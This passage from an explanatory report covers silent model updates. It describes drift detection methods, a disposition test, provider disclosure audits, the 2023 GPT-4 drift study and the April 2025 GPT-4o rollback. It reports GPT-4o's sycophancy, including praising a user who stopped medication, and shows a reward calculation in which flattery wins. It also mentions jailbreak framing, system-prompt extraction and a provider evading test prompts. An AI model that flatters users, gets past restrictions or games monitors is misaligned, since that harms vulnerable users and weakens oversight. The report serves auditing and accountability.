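Here *n* is the number of different tokens observed. If three tokens average −0.7, −1.6 and −2.3 in one period and −0.8, −1.5 and −2.6 in the next, S is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3, or about 0.17. A permutation test shows whether a value that large is unusual for this model.

To measure accuracy, the team altered each of five small open models in 58 ways, by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. The accuracy figure in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so random guessing would get 0.5. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

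| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so it's uncertain whether tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions. Tracking clearly costs less, though, and it was much better at catching small changes. It reliably noticed when the researchers had deleted about one weight in a thousand. The algebra questions only did so when one in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing when half were. All the methods struggled to detect LoRA, a form of extra training that changes the weights very little.

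At that price, the researchers could watch 189 real endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They collected over 1.7 million responses and found 37 likely changes. An endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
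| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0.86** | **37** | **42.8** | **189** |

These rates are probably too low. The method could detect a single step of extra training in the laboratory, but in the field the team counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. The team therefore didn't count smaller updates, including many that a customer might notice.

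The counts of zero changes for DeepSeek and OpenAI need the same caution. DeepSeek's covers about five weeks on one endpoint. OpenAI's is more informative, but zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, if changes arrive independently.

Thirty-four of the 37 changes affected models with openly published weights, which most of these companies host but did not train. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure count as the sellers of closed models, the rate was about 0.3 changes a year for closed models and 1.1 for open ones. A host can change how it compresses and runs an open model even though the published weights stay the same.

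Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers in June and July 2025 to ask what had happened. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the providers' help, outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 changes involved new weights. At least one looks trivial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a cosmetic change to the tokenizer.

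The method also has limits. Only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. A change that makes answers shorter may not affect the first token. API requests can't reveal changes to the system prompt of the provider's chat app. A provider that recognized the letter "x" as a test could also keep serving the old model for that prompt alone. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes single-token checks of those models impossible there, whatever the reason for the rule.

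Some of the same researchers later developed a method that doesn't need log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most likely token. For most inputs, one token is clearly the most likely, and a small change in the weights doesn't alter that. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding noise decides which one the model outputs. Even a tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and a service that used to alternate between two answers begins to give only one. To find such inputs, the researchers send many short random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer.

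A tie can look broken by chance even when the model hasn't changed. If the two tokens are equally likely, three tries give the same answer a quarter of the time. So the method averages over five inputs, and the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice that on January 29, 2026, Together AI had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different one. The log-probability study had no such confirmation for any of its 37 changes.

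### Detecting a change in disposition

An alarm from any of these methods means that the service's output has shifted, but the insurer can't tell from it whether the model has become more likely to deceive customers or just uses more commas. Kaplan built a test for the first kind of change. He calls a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, its disposition. He checks how small a difference in disposition the test can detect, much as a laboratory checks a scale.

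The test has three sets of prompts. The first has 30 questions about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs, and the second has 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions appears in six wordings. The third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. A second language model labels each reply as aligned or not, and the score is the percentage of aligned replies. Because six wordings of one question tend to get similar answers, Kaplan calculates his margins of error from the 30 questions rather than the 180 wordings.

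For the null test, he ran every version of every model twice. On the self-interest questions, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance. He defines the test's resolution as the smallest change it would detect 80 percent of the time, or 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, the resolution was about 3 percentage points at best, for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Most of the noise came from the tested models' own randomness and little from the labeling model, so halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions.

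Kaplan then trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice that included a known share of subtly harmful advice. When that share was three quarters, Qwen with step-by-step reasoning switched on scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest than a copy trained only on good advice, a difference well within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. The interaction in the four-cell comparison of model and context is therefore about 29 points, nearly the whole effect.

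Reasoning can hide a change in a model's disposition, which makes the change hard to date. If a provider alters the disposition in March without visible effect, then cuts reasoning effort in June to save money, outsiders would see the behavior worsen in June and probably blame whatever had changed that month. Testing with reasoning both on and off would have caught the shift in March, though not every provider lets customers turn reasoning off.

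The test hasn't yet been tried on a real provider update or a closed model. Its readings of the same unmodified model also varied by up to 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest change it can detect, and API customers can't choose their server. But the test does at least state the smallest change it can detect. Kaplan points out that no earlier study of deployed models does this, including one in which the balance of harmful and helpful behavior on a GPT-5 endpoint reversed within two months.

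### The GPT-4o snapshot that seemed to change

Even a large, statistically solid change can have an uncertain cause. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied an agent that could answer questions using any of 11 strategies, such as working step by step or reasoning by analogy. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared the results, and the agent raised the weight of strategies that won and lowered the weight of those that lost. Liu measured whether preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another, using a coefficient that is zero if the earlier training makes no difference to the final weights.

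In May 2026, eight runs gave an average coefficient of 1.18, a strong effect. In June, all eight runs of the same procedure gave exactly zero. Both batches requested the same dated snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which isn't supposed to change. A permutation test showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. Liu concluded that a silent model update was "the only plausible explanation."

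There are at least three other possible explanations. Liu reached the model through api2d, a reseller that passes requests on. The reseller could have switched to another model, or kept the model and changed the settings, for example by adding a system prompt. The fault could also lie in Liu's own program. If the judge's verdicts never arrived, or the program couldn't read them, the agent's weights would never change, and the coefficient would be exactly zero in every run. A real but weaker preference would probably leave small, uneven values. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result as a data artifact because its preference score and accuracy were both zero. That preference score is zero only when all the weights are equal.

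The effect also reappeared on June 27, when Liu ran the experiment on the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and got coefficients of about 1 again. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks or serve different versions to different customers. The paper lists a replication through the official API as completed, citing the DMXAPI run, but elsewhere says nobody attempted one.

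Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check a reseller by repeatedly asking its service to pick from a short list, such as letters or colors. Models consistently pick some options oddly often, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint that an auditor can compare with that of the official service. With five questions and 250 requests, costing less than five cents, the method detected most substitutions among 16 models. But changed settings can also cause a mismatch when the model is the same, so the auditor learns that the reseller's service differs from the official one without necessarily learning what differs.

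To settle a case like Liu's, a researcher would send the experiment and a set of fingerprint questions through api2d, DMXAPI and OpenAI's own API on the same day, while the effect is missing.

| Explanation | Evidence so far | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI changed the snapshot | The effect was back by June 27 on another route | The effect is missing on all three routes, and the fingerprint from OpenAI's own API has moved since May |
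| The reseller switched models | Liu used a reseller for both batches | The effect is missing only through api2d, and its fingerprint matches another model |
| The reseller changed the settings | The same | The effect is missing only through api2d, and OpenAI's API gives the same fingerprint under those settings |
| Liu's program failed | All eight runs gave exactly zero | The effect is missing on all three routes, the fingerprints haven't moved, and the logs contain no usable verdicts |

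The first and last rows depend on records from before the change, which log-probability tracking would have supplied. Chauvin and colleagues tracked this snapshot on OpenAI's API from June to December 2025 and found no change, but their tracking ended months too early to help Liu.

### What providers disclose

Detection would matter less if providers announced their changes and let outsiders confirm which model they were using. Abraham and Bucknall used their Silent Updates Scorecard to assess how far providers do this. The scorecard has 29 questions on matters such as version names, changelogs, retirements and safety evaluations, plus four for companies that host other firms' models. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models and to seven hosts. The nine averaged 16.4 points out of 37 (44.4 percent). OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

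| What outsiders can find or do | Providers |
|---|---|
| Versions or dates in model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Benchmark the model under the terms of service | 3 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
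| A safety evaluation that names a fixed version available in the API | 1 of 9 |
| Confirm that the model being served is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |

The bottom rows matter most to the insurer, which may have chosen its model partly because of a published safety evaluation and can't confirm that the evaluation applies to the model answering its customers. For instance, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes models called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but doesn't connect those names to `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, the snapshot offered in the API. Anthropic comes closest to making the match possible because it names a fixed version, but some of the results it reports are the highest scores from several internal versions. The position is worse in chat apps, because none of the seven companies that run one discloses which snapshot it uses.

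The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files, so any change to the files changes the code. A tester who records the hash can later check whether the host is serving the same files.

Contracts are another obstacle. Cohere came second on the scorecard, yet its terms prohibit benchmarking. Five other providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, restrict the use of their models to build competing products, and the wording could also cover benchmarking. The insurer could therefore face legal risk for asking its daily questions, or at least for publishing the results.

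The totals are rougher than the individual findings. One person scored the providers and a co-author checked the evidence behind each score, but nobody else scored them independently. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four, of the providers that document changes in the behavior of existing versions. The scorecard measures only what outsiders can see, so a low score isn't evidence that a provider changes its models more often.

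A separate audit reached the same main result. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the documentation of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 organizations' documentation let a reader connect a published safety evaluation to the system in service. The audit's four small tests also showed that behavior could vary with the host, the language of the question and the date. The paper concludes that outsiders cannot cleanly attribute those differences to a particular cause without a public link between the service and an evaluated version.

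The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document them and monitor them after release, and a code of practice adds measures on reporting updates. But Abraham and Bucknall find that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. European Commission guidance suggests a threshold based on the computing power a modification uses, and it applies mainly to further training. A new system prompt or safety filter can greatly change a model's answers while using almost no computing power.

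Their proposal replaces those words with three triggers. A large enough shift in a model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a large fixed set of prompts would require the provider to update its documentation. The provider would also have to record any change to a component, such as the system prompt, the router or a safety filter, in a public log within a set time. The proposal would also protect researchers who benchmark models in good faith from contract terms that now discourage such testing.

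The proposal's numbers are only illustrations, and it predicts that providers would learn to keep their models steady on the test prompts while letting them drift elsewhere. With 30 questions per trait, Kaplan's test would miss most 2-point changes, so a regulator couldn't use it to enforce a drift threshold of that size. The component log doesn't have this problem, since it records the change itself instead of its effects, but it depends on the provider to make the entry.

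## Did ChatGPT get worse between March and June 2023?

OpenAI named and dated the models it released in June 2023, so the update wasn't silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, but people still spent the summer arguing about what had changed. On June 13, OpenAI introduced new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). It said it would move the aliases `gpt-4` and `gpt-3.5-turbo` to the new versions two weeks later. The notice focused on function calling, which lets a model pass a request to other software in a fixed format. It didn't mention arithmetic, refusals or code formatting, where outsiders soon found large changes.

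Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and some thought OpenAI had weakened it to save computing power. Peter Welinder, the company's vice president for product, denied on July 13 that it had made GPT-4 "dumber." He guessed that people notice more flaws once they use a model heavily, according to the news site The Decoder (2023). In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) was inclined to agree, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

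Users had been complaining for about two months when Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reviewed the evidence that July in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The June models can't explain the first complaints unless ChatGPT ran those models before OpenAI announced them.

### A side-by-side test

On July 18, three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published figures that seemed to settle the matter. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same prompts to the March and June snapshots of both models through OpenAI's API. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to a low 0.1. They began with four tasks and added four more in a revision two weeks later, as the changelog of their public repository, *LLM Drifts*, records. These are the revised results, in percent:

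| Task and measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites, correct | 84.0 → 51.1 | 49.6 → 76.2 |
| Counting "happy numbers," correct | 83.6 → 35.2 | 30.6 → 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions, answered directly | 21.0 → 5.0 | 2.0 → 8.0 |
| Opinion survey, answered | 97.6 → 22.1 | up 2 points |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches, correct | 1.2 → 37.8 | down almost 9 points |
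| Easy programming problems, output runs and passes | 52.0 → 10.0 | 22.0 → 2.0 |
| US medical licensing exam, correct | 86.6 → 82.4 | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles, correct | up 2 points | up 2 points |

OpenAI still served the March versions, so the researchers could compare old and new without having saved anything from March. Both models received identical prompts, so new customers or harder questions can't explain a difference between them, though either could explain user complaints. The comparison does rely on OpenAI's promise not to change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs.

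Chance explains little of the change between March and June. On the opinion survey, 27 percent of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the two snapshots, but at most 7 percent differed when Chen and colleagues ran the same snapshot twice. Kaplan, whose detection method came three years later, calls those repeat runs the closest published equivalent to his null test.

The study is much weaker as evidence about what people experienced in ChatGPT. It tested the models through the API, and OpenAI regularly adjusted the app separately. Few users ask a chatbot whether 17077 is prime, as one test question did, and none of the tests involved a conversation of several turns.

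"Worse" also doesn't describe the table very well, because the two models moved in opposite directions on five of the eight tasks. GPT-4 directly answered fewer of the questions that the researchers thought a model shouldn't answer. It also became harder to jailbreak, or trick past its restrictions. When the researchers wrapped the same questions in a story that cast the model as an amoral chatbot, the March version of GPT-4 answered 78 percent and the June version 31 percent.

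Its refusals got shorter, though. Responses to sensitive questions averaged more than 600 characters in March and about 140 in June, as one-line apologies replaced paragraph-long explanations. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 to 8 percent on these questions could be chance, since there were only 100.

Zou told Fortune that tuning a model for some tasks can have unintended effects on others, and he offered this as an explanation for the mixed results (Confino, 2023). The study can't test his explanation because OpenAI didn't disclose what it had trained the June models to do differently. But his explanation fits the results better than deliberate weakening does, and Zaharia confirmed that the paper wasn't alleging that OpenAI had weakened the models on purpose.

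### Five hundred primes

The paper became famous for a result in its first version that isn't in the table. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. The researchers had asked the models about 500 different numbers, but Confino's article described the March result as GPT-4 getting one number, 17077, right 97.6 percent of the time.

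Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A program that always answers "composite" would score 0 percent on that test, 100 percent on a list of composites, and 50 percent on a list with equal numbers of each. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100, 0 and 50 percent on the same lists. Neither program can do any arithmetic, but on the original test the one that answers "prime" would have looked perfect and the other hopeless.

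Narayanan and Kapoor tested the four snapshots on 500 composites and found that they behaved much like these two programs. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite." GPT-3.5 switched the other way. They concluded that all four were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

The revised paper added 500 composite numbers to address the criticism. GPT-4's drop in accuracy shrank from 95.2 percentage points to 32.9, so about two-thirds of the original drop came from the choice of numbers. The June version scored close to 50 percent because it called about 99 percent of all the numbers composite, when only half were.

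### Easy and hard composites

That leaves a drop of 32.9 points. If both versions of GPT-4 were only guessing, the March version should also have scored about 50 percent on the balanced list, but it scored 84 percent.

Chen and colleagues drew their composite numbers uniformly from all those between 1,000 and 20,000. Of those, 67 percent are even or end in 5, so the last digit is enough to identify them as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor blocked such shortcuts by using only products of two primes and excluding every number with a factor below 30. Only about one in 19 composites in that range meets their criteria, so a uniform sample of 500 would contain about 27.

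A crude rule shows how much this matters. Suppose a program answers "composite" if the last digit is even or 5, and "prime" otherwise.

| Rule or model | 500 primes | 500 uniform composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Last-digit rule | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | about 70% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | almost 100% | 51.1% |

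GPT-4's scores on the composites can be calculated from its overall scores and its scores on the primes. For March, this gives 2 × 84.0 − 97.6 = 70.4. The last-digit rule scores within a point of the March version overall. It would score zero on Narayanan and Kapoor's list, where the March version answered "prime" nearly every time. So the two results are compatible, and the March version may have been doing little more than checking the last digit and otherwise guessing "prime."

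This is an inference from totals, but the published transcripts tend to support it. Chen and colleagues report that the March version correctly identified composites divisible by 2 or 5, and quote its answers for 16450 and 9175. Its answer for 4323, which is 3 × 1441, reported that the division left a remainder and classified the number as prime. Its answer for 19997 listed every prime up to 139 as a divisor to check, then ruled them all out without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor read this as imitation of reasoning. Chen and colleagues sampled eight of the March answers and judged the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. Their repository contains the individual answers, so anyone can check how the March version did on composites ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

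If the inference is right, GPT-4 lost a last-digit check under this prompt between March and June, not the ability to test for primes.

### Capability and behavior

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger point doesn't depend on primes. They distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behavior, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model can have a capability and not display it. In their account, capabilities come from pre-training, which costs too much to repeat, while post-training brings out some of them and suppresses others. One should therefore expect an update between March and June to change behavior a great deal and capability very little. (The argument has weakened since 2023, as post-training has come to add more capability.)

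The paper has a set of results that bears on this directly. The number questions asked the model to "think step by step," an instruction known as chain-of-thought prompting, because models tend to do better at such problems when they write out intermediate steps. The researchers also asked the questions without it. That gives the four-cell comparison of model and context, with the prompt as the context. GPT-4's accuracy was:

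| Task and prompt | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, plain question | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 |
| Primes, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| Happy numbers, plain question | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 |

The happy-number results are harder to dismiss than the prime-number results. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1 instead of entering a loop. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The task was to count the happy numbers in a short interval. The correct counts went up to four, so the March version could not have got 83.6 percent of them right by always giving the same answer. It must have been doing a good deal of the calculation.

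The June version mostly answered that an interval contained one happy number. About one number in seven is happy and the intervals held six to ten numbers, so that answer is often right by chance. The version's 35.2 percent accuracy is roughly what always guessing "one" should produce.

The June version did no worse than the March version on the plain question. It did worse only when told to work step by step, and the interaction between version and instruction, −53.4 points, is larger than the total drop. The June version had stopped writing out steps, and the March version did just as badly without them. The average answer fell from 2,163.5 characters to 10.0 on happy numbers, and from 638.3 to 3.9 on primes, about the length of "[No]."

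This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a model that doesn't write the steps may still be able to carry them out, but it doesn't prove their account. In a talk that October, they said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability, but neither their article nor the paper reports a prompt that got the June version back to 84 percent on either task. Without such a prompt, outsiders can't tell whether the capability was lost or just not elicited.

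GPT-3.5's improvement on primes also came partly from a change in behavior. The March version tended to write "[No]" first and work through the problem afterward. Sometimes it then correctly concluded that the number was prime, but only the first answer counted. The June version wrote out the steps before answering.

### Correct code that would not run

The programming test is the clearest case of a score falling sharply while the underlying ability remained. The researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming, asked GPT-4 for "the code only," and submitted its responses to the site's automatic judge. Between March and June, the share of answers the judge accepted fell from 52 to 10 percent.

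The June version had started putting its code between lines of backtick marks, which a chat window uses to display text as code. The marks make an answer easier to read in ChatGPT but cause an error in a Python program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be more helpful. They also wrote, not quite accurately, that the paper hadn't checked whether the code was correct. An answer counted only if it passed the judge's tests, but the judge couldn't separate the code from the marks.

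For the revision, Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the answers again.

| Model | As written, March → June | With extra text removed, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% → 10% | 52% → 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% → 2% | 46% → 48% |

The 42-point fall became an 18-point rise. With only 50 problems the rise might be chance, but the programs clearly hadn't got worse. Each result is correct for a different kind of deployer. A deployer that fed the raw answers into other software would have seen most of its working programs fail, while one that showed them to a programmer would have seen better code, or at least no worse. Zou told VentureBeat that a sudden change in behavior can break a whole pipeline when software depends on the output.

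Formatting may also explain much of GPT-4's improvement on the Wikipedia questions, from 1.2 percent correct in March to 37.8 percent in June. The researchers used a ready-made agent from LangChain, a popular toolkit, which requires the model to reply in a particular format. The March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, so the agent returned an error.

### Was GPT-4 worse at following instructions?

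In their revision, Chen and colleagues proposed that the changes had a common cause, a decline in GPT-4's ability to follow users' instructions. They tested simple instructions that had little to do with any task. When they told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied 99.5 percent of the time and the June version 0.5 percent. When they told it not to say "sorry" or mention being an AI, compliance fell from 74 to 19 percent.

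The first of these results has the same weakness as the code test. The June version put its answer in brackets but capitalized the first letter, and the scoring counted that as a failure. Software that ignored capitals would have been almost unaffected. The second result is more convincing because an apology is hard to mistake for anything else.

The June version also did worse at following combined instructions. It handled "add a comma to each word" and "remove quotations" about as well as the March version when it got them one at a time, but did 24 points worse when it got both at once.

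Weaker instruction following doesn't fully explain the table, though. GPT-4 got better at LangChain's required format over the same period, and GPT-3.5's scores moved a lot even though its instruction following showed no consistent change. For the number tasks, the explanation nearly restates the finding, because the researchers had observed that the model didn't write steps when told to. OpenAI listed instruction following among the things it was trying to improve. The June version probably followed some kinds of instruction better and others worse, and prompts written for the March version happened to rely on several that it followed worse.

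### What a new prompt could recover

If so, the update's effect on a deployer should depend on the deployer's prompt. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) tested this in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* with the same two snapshots of GPT-3.5. They used four prompts to ask the model to label online comments and programmers' discussions on GitHub as toxic or non-toxic. The figures are accuracy percentages.

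| Prompt | Online comments, March → June | GitHub discussions, March → June |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, then the text | 76.7 → 67.1 | 81.0 → 82.2 |
| The text, then the short instruction | 74.3 → 74.5 | 79.9 → 86.2 |
| Detailed instruction | 91.5 → 92.8 | 86.8 → 85.6 |
| Short instruction with two examples | 73.3 → 77.4 | 81.6 → 77.6 |

On the online comments, a deployer using the first prompt would have reported that the update made GPT-3.5 much worse, while one using the last prompt would have reported that the model improved. On the GitHub discussions, the score with the last prompt fell by four points, although that is only seven of the 174 discussions. A deployer who lost 9.6 points with the short instruction could have switched to the detailed one and scored well above the old score.

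The accuracies in the first column mostly measure how often the model flagged harmless comments, a flaw similar to the one at issue in the prime-number dispute. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic, so a program that always answered "non-toxic" would have scored 95.9 percent, higher than any prompt in the table.

A later model replacement also caused failures that rewriting the prompts fixed. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a product that turns plain-language questions into database queries. Its prompts passed all the company's tests on an early version of GPT-4 but 98 percent of them on GPT-4.1. In its guide to GPT-4.1, OpenAI warned that the model followed explicit instructions more closely and inferred unstated ones less. The engineers spelled out what their old prompts had left implicit, such as the exact output format and the need to work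 out which database columns a question referred to. The new prompts passed every test. The company keeps revising prompts until they do, so the perfect score was expected, but it shows that GPT-4.1 could do the work all along.

Rewriting the prompt doesn't always help, and sometimes the new model performs no worse with the old one. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, as they describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. With the old prompt unchanged, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave correct answers about five points more often than Claude 3 Haiku had. The team then tried five adapted prompts, written by hand or by automatic optimizers, and none was clearly better than the original. Another candidate, Qwen3-32B, at first couldn't reliably produce the required output format, but adding a few examples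 to the prompt quickly fixed that.

The June 2023 weights did cause the changes that Chen and colleagues measured, since replacing the March weights under a fixed prompt was enough to produce them. One possible exception is the change on sensitive questions, where the researchers suspected a stronger "safety layer." If that layer was a separate filter, the weights may not have caused that change. The prompts were also causes. The code failures required both a model that added backticks and a deployer that ran its output unedited.

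Given time, deployers could often fix the part of the problem that came from their prompts. On July 20, two days after the paper appeared, OpenAI acknowledged that a new version may do worse on some tasks and advised developers to pin the version they relied on. It had planned to shut down the March snapshots that September, but after hearing from customers, it kept them until at least June 2024. This gave deployers nine more months to change their prompts.

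## What did the release and withdrawal of the April 2025 GPT-4o update show?

The April 2025 GPT-4o update lasted about four days in ChatGPT. Researchers who compared ChatGPT's models in 2023 had more time, because OpenAI kept serving the March versions for months after releasing the June ones. Users complained that the GPT-4o update flattered them, and OpenAI agreed and restored the previous version. Such a reversal normally gives better evidence than a one-way update, but OpenAI rewrote the system prompt before withdrawing the weights, so it removed two possible causes of the flattery within about two days of each other.

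### From rollout to rollback

By OpenAI's account, the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. The company watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours to keep the service stable.

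By then users had filled social media with examples. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on ideas for an outline. ChatGPT called her material "absolutely pivotal" and praised her instincts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying cases. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another person wrote that after an hour of conversation, the model insisted they were a messenger from God. OpenAI also said the problem went beyond flattery, since the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

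These reports are good evidence that the updated model behaved this way, but they can't show how often it did, or how much more often than a week earlier. People post the strangest answers they get, and a screenshot usually leaves out whatever the user wrote earlier or had stored in ChatGPT's memory.

### How the new weights learned to flatter

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when adjusting the model's default personality. A few days later, it gave a more specific explanation. The update had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been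 limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it separately. A calculation with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 0.5 lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

- With all the weight on the primary signal, the honest reply wins by 0.3.
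- With 30 percent of the weight on thumbs, the honest reply still wins, by 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06.
- If some other change narrows the honest reply's lead on the primary signal to 0.2, and thumbs have no weight, the honest reply wins by 0.2.
- With both changes, the result is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.01, and the flattering reply wins.

In reinforcement learning, even a margin of 0.01 can change a model's behavior substantially if it is in the same direction across thousands of conversations. An engineer who tested the two changes separately would have found nothing wrong with either.

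Some independent evidence supports the idea that human approval can reward flattery. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 common misconceptions, which found that preference models, which learn to predict what people will like, often favored a well-written reply that confirmed the misconception over a more accurate one. Thumbs ratings probably have the same weakness. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, conceded in a public Q&A that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

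OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and it doesn't report retraining the same model without the thumbs signal, which would test the explanation. Its two statements are also hard to reconcile. In the later one, OpenAI presents the thumbs ratings as a signal new to this update, which surprised Willison because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. In the earlier one, OpenAI says it generally uses thumbs feedback to shape its models. OpenAI may have used the ratings before in some other way. But if it had also trained earlier updates on them, the flattery may have started before April 24.

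OpenAI saw cases in which a user's stored memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. A stored note that a user has spent a month on a novel, for example, could give the model more to praise and make praise seem more likely to please. Memory is part of the deployment context rather than the weights, but the update also changed how the model used it. If that change contributed to the flattery, two people using the same new weights that weekend could have had quite different experiences.

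### The prompt changed before the weights did

The system prompt is a plausible cause, along with the changes training made to the weights. Georgetown Law quotes a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects."

OpenAI's two statements don't give the prompt's wording. Goldman reports a version from a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have tricked the model into revealing it. In that version, the problematic prompt told the model to adapt to the user and to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The revised one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly" and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Models can invent text when asked for their hidden instructions, so the exact words are uncertain, but they fit what McLaughlin wrote.

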